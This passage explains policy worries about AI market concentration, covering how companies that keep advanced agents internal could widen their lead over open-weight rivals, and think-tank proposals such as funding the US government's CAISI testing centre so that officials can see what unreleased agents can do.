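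Several researchers worry about this outcome. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in artificial general intelligence that reinforces itself and becomes lasting. An article in Lawfare describes a related process outside the laboratories. As businesses use AI, AI companies can absorb their customers' expertise into their models. This would widen the gap with open-weight alternatives and eventually let these companies compete with their own customers.

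Open-weight followers could take much longer to match an agent that a company withholds than the published lag of four to eight months. That lag is for models the leaders have released, which followers can study and distil. They can't copy an agent that stays inside a company, and they might not even know what it can do. The agent would also help the company build the next one. If the lag were just as short for unreleased agents, newcomers wouldn't have to wait long for something comparable, which would limit how much the company could gain by withholding its agent.

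CNAS (2026) warned in a separate report that a near-monopoly could leave the United States dependent on a company too big to fail, while a more decentralised market would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and agree on safety practices. IFP, another American think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. It also wants CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability. To do that well, officials would need to see what companies' unreleased agents can do, because a company may use an agent internally for months before releasing it as a product.
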